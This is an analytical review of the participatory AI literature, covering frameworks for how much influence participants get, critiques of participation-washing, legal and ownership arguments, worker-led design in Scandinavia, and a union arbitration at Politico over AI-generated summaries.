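The content moderators' project is part of a wider movement, participatory AI, which tries to involve the people an AI system affects in designing and governing it. Some of its writers build on Muller's work, while others reach similar views without citing it, usually starting from the same Scandinavian history. People close to the movement make the main criticism of it, that much of what is called participation gives people little influence. This criticism applies to some of Muller's own studies.

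### How much say participants get

Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, built a framework for comparing projects. They drew it from nine traditions, ranging from participatory design to theories of voting, and they cite Muller's third-space chapter, including its warning about adding users and stirring. For any project they ask why it needs participants, what those participants can influence, who they are and how they take part. Each answer falls somewhere on a scale from consulting people to letting them own the process. Suppose a hospital wants AI software to plan nurses' shifts:

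| Mode | What the nurses would do |
|---|---|
| Consult | Say which kinds of shift they prefer |
| Include | Discuss several plans that managers have drawn up |
| Collaborate | Help design the plans that managers choose from |
| Own | Decide how the process runs and what comes out of it |

Delgado and colleagues want each project to decide in advance how much authority its participants will have, so that nobody mistakes a survey for shared control. They don't insist that every project reach the last row.

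They then applied the framework to 80 research papers about designing AI systems with participants and found that participation was mostly consultation. Every project let participants shape the user interface. Only eight involved them in setting the system's scope and purpose, and only eight took their input on the model itself, such as which features it used. Project leads chose the participants in 74 cases. Eighteen projects met the same people more than once, and three involved community members from start to finish.

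None of the 80 projects let participants rule out AI. The researchers' search method weakens this evidence, because they looked for papers about designing AI systems, and a project whose participants had turned AI down would probably not have produced one. The search method does not explain the other figures as easily.

Interviews with 12 of the papers' authors suggest some reasons. Several described targets set by the leaders of their organisations, and academics had to fit their projects around funding and semesters. One person in industry admitted that "participatory" often meant two hours, but thought this was better than nothing. Delgado and colleagues disagree, at least where a token exercise exploits people or replaces a more serious one.

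Some teams also replaced participants with stand-ins. Teachers role-played children, for example, and employees of technology companies spoke for their own demographic groups. In other projects, people trained a model to vote on their behalf. One interviewee who had built such models found that many people's priorities had changed by the end of the training. Liao and Muller's plan to turn stories into reward functions would run into the same problem.

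Under this framework, the nanny-robot study and the AutoML survey were both mostly consultation. Consultation is a reasonable way to do research, but it falls well short of shared decision-making.

More recent writers describe participation similarly, though mostly without new counts. In *Co-Producing AI*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) say that most participation is still brief or confined to one phase of a project, but the studies they cite as evidence are from 2022. In *Participatory AI & Social Justice*, a proposal for a panel at the HCI conference CHI, Lupetti, Harrington and colleagues (2026) draw on earlier criticism and call participation short-term and consultative.

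In most of the five case studies in *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025), participants helped identify problems and design interfaces, while researchers or companies made the core technical choices. The team drew the cases from its own networks, so they may not be typical. But the team strongly favours participation and had little reason to understate the participants' role.

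### Work, consultation and justice

An organisation is accused of "participation-washing" when it calls a process participatory but gives participants no real influence, or when it uses people's unpaid labour in the name of participation. Sloane, Moss and colleagues brought this charge against machine learning in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), which does not cite Muller. Sloane and colleagues, who distinguish three kinds of participation, published a longer version in 2022.

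In participation as work, people supply the data or labour that a system depends on. The image dataset ImageNet contains photographs taken by hundreds of thousands of people and labelled by crowdworkers. Web users do similar work when they classify pictures to pass a reCAPTCHA, a test meant to block automated programs. Few of these people have any say over the systems they help build, and many don't know they are helping.

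Participation as consultation consists of short exercises such as workshops. Sloane and colleagues point to cities that require a workshop before they approve a building project. The experts can hold the workshop, ignore what residents tell them and still get the permit.

Participation as justice means a long-term partnership that tries to address the causes of harm. One of their examples is a residents' association at Atlantic Towers in Brooklyn, which resisted a technology its members thought harmful. This looks more like opposition than participation in the usual sense, because nobody had invited the residents to a design workshop. The example also shows that people can influence a technology without helping to design it.

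The remedies Sloane and colleagues propose follow the same division. Companies should ask people for consent before using their labour, let them opt out, and pay those who agree. Consultation should suit its setting, and partnerships for justice should last. Pay deals with only one of the two faults, though. An annotator may be well paid and still have no way to question an instruction, and a committee volunteer may have a veto.

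Lupetti and colleagues doubt that participation as work counts as participation by the standards of participatory design, since the workers lack power over the process. Sloane and colleagues deliberately call it participation to draw attention to what developers owe the people they rely on. One risk is that a company could call its annotators participants without changing anything else.

Sloane and colleagues also suspect that design justice inside a company is close to a contradiction in terms. Companies profit by selling one product in many settings at little extra cost, whereas a real partnership needs time and money in each setting. This conflict is a reason to expect partnerships to be rare and under pressure, but it does not show that they are impossible.

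### Who can say no

In *Beyond Participatory AI*, Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) argue that the movement has paid too little attention to law and ownership. They use the philosophical idea of domination, which means being subject to someone else's arbitrary power. A benevolent dictator still dominates people, because nothing guarantees that the good treatment will continue. Maas and Moreno Inglés see a milder version of this when developers invite people to take part but can exclude them at any moment, or choose which of their suggestions to consider.

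The European Union's AI Act only encourages companies to involve stakeholders where relevant or appropriate, which leaves the choice with the companies. Maas and Moreno Inglés want participation to have "teeth". They would have the law put an independent person into the design process to advise on whom to include and to check how developers treat participants' input. Developers would have to disclose what participants told them and how they used it, and participants could contest the result. This would make participants harder to ignore, but developers would still make the final decision unless a successful challenge could change the design.

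Maas and Moreno Inglés also argue on economic grounds that better workshops would leave the balance of power largely as it is, because a few large companies control most of the computing power, data and other assets that AI requires. They suggest exploring alternatives such as cooperatives owned by workers and users, but admit that there is no clear roadmap.

They cite Muller and Liao's work on values as an example of instrumental participation, which aims to produce a better system. They are more interested in participation as something people are owed. "Instrumental" is a fair description of the design-fiction paper, but not of Muller's work as a whole, since the third-space chapter also appeals to workplace democracy.

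In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich disputed that people are owed a say in AI, arguing that participation is slow and expensive and can lead to worse decisions. As Maas and Moreno Inglés summarise his argument, these drawbacks would be justified if, for instance, a system coerced people, but AI creates no new coercion. They reply that people in modern societies can no longer opt out of AI.

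This reply stretches the meaning of coercion. People cannot easily opt out of electricity either, but few conclude that they should help design power stations. Software that sets nurses' shifts is a stronger example, because a nurse can lose their job for refusing a shift. Himmelreich could still answer that the power belongs to the employer and existed before the software. The Scandinavian unions would probably have agreed, which is why they bargained with employers.

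Gautam (2024), in *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism*, asks whether participatory design can question whether to build AI at all. Gautam, who cites Muller and Druin, calls the belief that AI is inevitable "AI realism". A workshop on improving an AI system may strengthen this belief, even if the participants criticise the system, because the workshop starts from the assumption that there will be one. The nanny-robot story had the same limitation, since the parents always bought the robot.

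Gautam's remedy is to include non-AI solutions in the exercise. The nurses might find that the hospital's problem is a shortage of staff, which no scheduling software can fix. Participants would also fill in a "labor accountability card" for any AI system they considered, listing how many people labelled its data, for how long and in what conditions. Companies often keep this information private, so participants might struggle to complete the card. Exploring alternatives also doesn't give participants the authority to choose one.

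Mushkani and colleagues go further and propose a veto for affected communities. Their plan would involve people in five phases, from defining the problem to maintaining the finished system, and pay for costs such as childcare and travel. They developed it in four workshops with 20 people in Montréal: nine researchers, six industry practitioners and five advocates from civil society. Most of the participants were therefore professionals, although the plan is meant to move authority to affected communities. The veto also does not settle who speaks for a community when its members disagree.

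### Local knowledge and worldwide models

The CHI panel included Liao, Muller's co-author on the nanny-robot study, and Laura Forlano, one of Sloane's co-authors. Goodwill alone would not solve a problem its proposal raised, which is that participation produces knowledge about particular people and places, while the developers of general-purpose models want behaviour that works almost everywhere. Researchers can learn from a workshop how the nurses on one ward like to swap shifts, but a company whose model serves hospitals, schools and law firms in dozens of countries has little use for that information. Building the ward's preferences into the model would impose them on everyone else.

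Elmqvist and colleagues mostly avoid the problem by working on systems that people adapt from a general model for a particular use. In one of their cases, Danish school students labelled the sentiment of sentences from Hans Christian Andersen's fairy tales. The project pooled the labels from several classrooms to train language models, which the classes could then use. The students directly affected how these models behaved, which is unusual among the projects in this literature, but they had no influence over the underlying general models.

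Participation can sometimes extend to many people. Elmqvist and colleagues point to a project that built machine translation for more than 30 African languages with help from contributors who had no formal training. Translation work is easy to divide because speakers of each language can judge the results in their own language. It is less clear how the same people could jointly decide what one shared model should refuse to do.

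### Reviving the Scandinavian approach

Elmqvist and colleagues, most of them at Aarhus University in Denmark, argue that AI now threatens skilled work much as computers did in the 1970s, and that the response should be similar. They list no work with Muller as first author, but they share the view that workers are experts in their own jobs. They adapt five principles from participatory design:

- Designers and users should learn from each other.
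- They should explore several possible futures.
- They should study how a new tool fits in with those people already use.
- Technology should strengthen groups as well as individuals.
- Design should serve democracy.

Their case from the LEGO Group shows both the value of this approach and how far it can fall short. The company's quality inspectors measure bricks, many of which look almost identical. The researchers visited the inspectors at work and tried out prototypes with them. The inspectors rejected augmented-reality glasses, and the project moved to a display built into the table, which recognised a brick and showed where to measure it. Involving the inspectors probably saved the company from buying equipment they disliked. But the researchers alone chose the AI methods, and they acknowledge that the case had no deep democratic element. They also had trouble getting time with the inspectors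 because the company was short of workers.

In this case the inspectors' knowledge improved the design, but they gained little power. A company has good reason to welcome that kind of participation, and the inspectors may well have preferred the result. But if the company had wanted to use the same cameras to time each inspector, the process would have given the inspectors no way to stop it.

Elmqvist and colleagues recognise that their model depends on strong unions and a political culture that many countries lack, and that it would be ironic to prescribe Scandinavian democracy to everyone else. They also think unions have weakened and that collective agreements rarely cover how AI systems are designed. They want unions to bargain over design again, so that participation no longer depends on a company's goodwill.

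### Workers' claims to a say in governance

Governance covers decisions about whether to use a system, what rules it must follow and who is responsible for harm. In *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (2021), Nataliya Nedzhvetskaya and JS Tan identify three grounds on which workers claim a part in these decisions. Workers may be subject to the system, like a nurse whose shifts it sets. They may have built it, like the engineer who wrote the software and can claim some control over the product of that work. Or they may know it closely, like a ward clerk who corrects its mistakes every morning and knows things about it that neither managers nor engineers do.

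Two of the grounds for participation, close knowledge and being subject to the system, match steps in Muller's argument. Another ground, having built the system, extends the argument to engineers and perhaps to data workers, but it is easy to dispute because employment contracts usually give the employer ownership of what employees make. Being subject to the system supports a share in the decision most directly, but it applies equally to patients, who have no union at the hospital.

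Current law does little to turn these claims into rights. Elmqvist and colleagues note that the AI Act lets affected people complain to a regulator and, in some cases, receive an explanation, but gives them no part in design. EU data protection law requires organisations to seek the views of affected people before some high-risk uses of data, but only "where appropriate".

Collective bargaining can produce firmer rules, as a dispute at the news organisation Politico shows. In late 2025 the NewsGuild, a union of journalists in the United States and Canada, began a campaign called "News, Not Slop", which demanded that publishers keep people in charge of journalism and protect their jobs. Its members at Politico already had a contract that required management to give 60 days' notice, and a chance to bargain, before introducing technology that would substantially change their work. The contract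 also required any use of AI to gather news to meet the company's ethical standards and involve human oversight.

Politico had nevertheless published live AI summaries of political events in 2024 and later offered subscribers a tool that generated reports. The union took the case to arbitration, and in November 2025 the arbitrator ruled that the company had broken the contract.

The contract had the enforcement power that Maas and Moreno Inglés ask for, because someone other than the employer decided whether the employer had kept its promise. Lupetti and colleagues describe Dynamo, a website where 470 crowdworkers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk registered in six months to organise. The workers produced guidelines for academics who hired them, covering fair pay and respectful treatment, but they had no contract to enforce.

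Even so, the journalists' power was limited. The ruling came more than a year after the first summaries appeared. The contract gave the union a right to notice and bargaining but no veto, so Politico could still introduce AI tools if it followed the procedure. Readers of the summaries also had an interest in their accuracy, but they were not a party to the contract.
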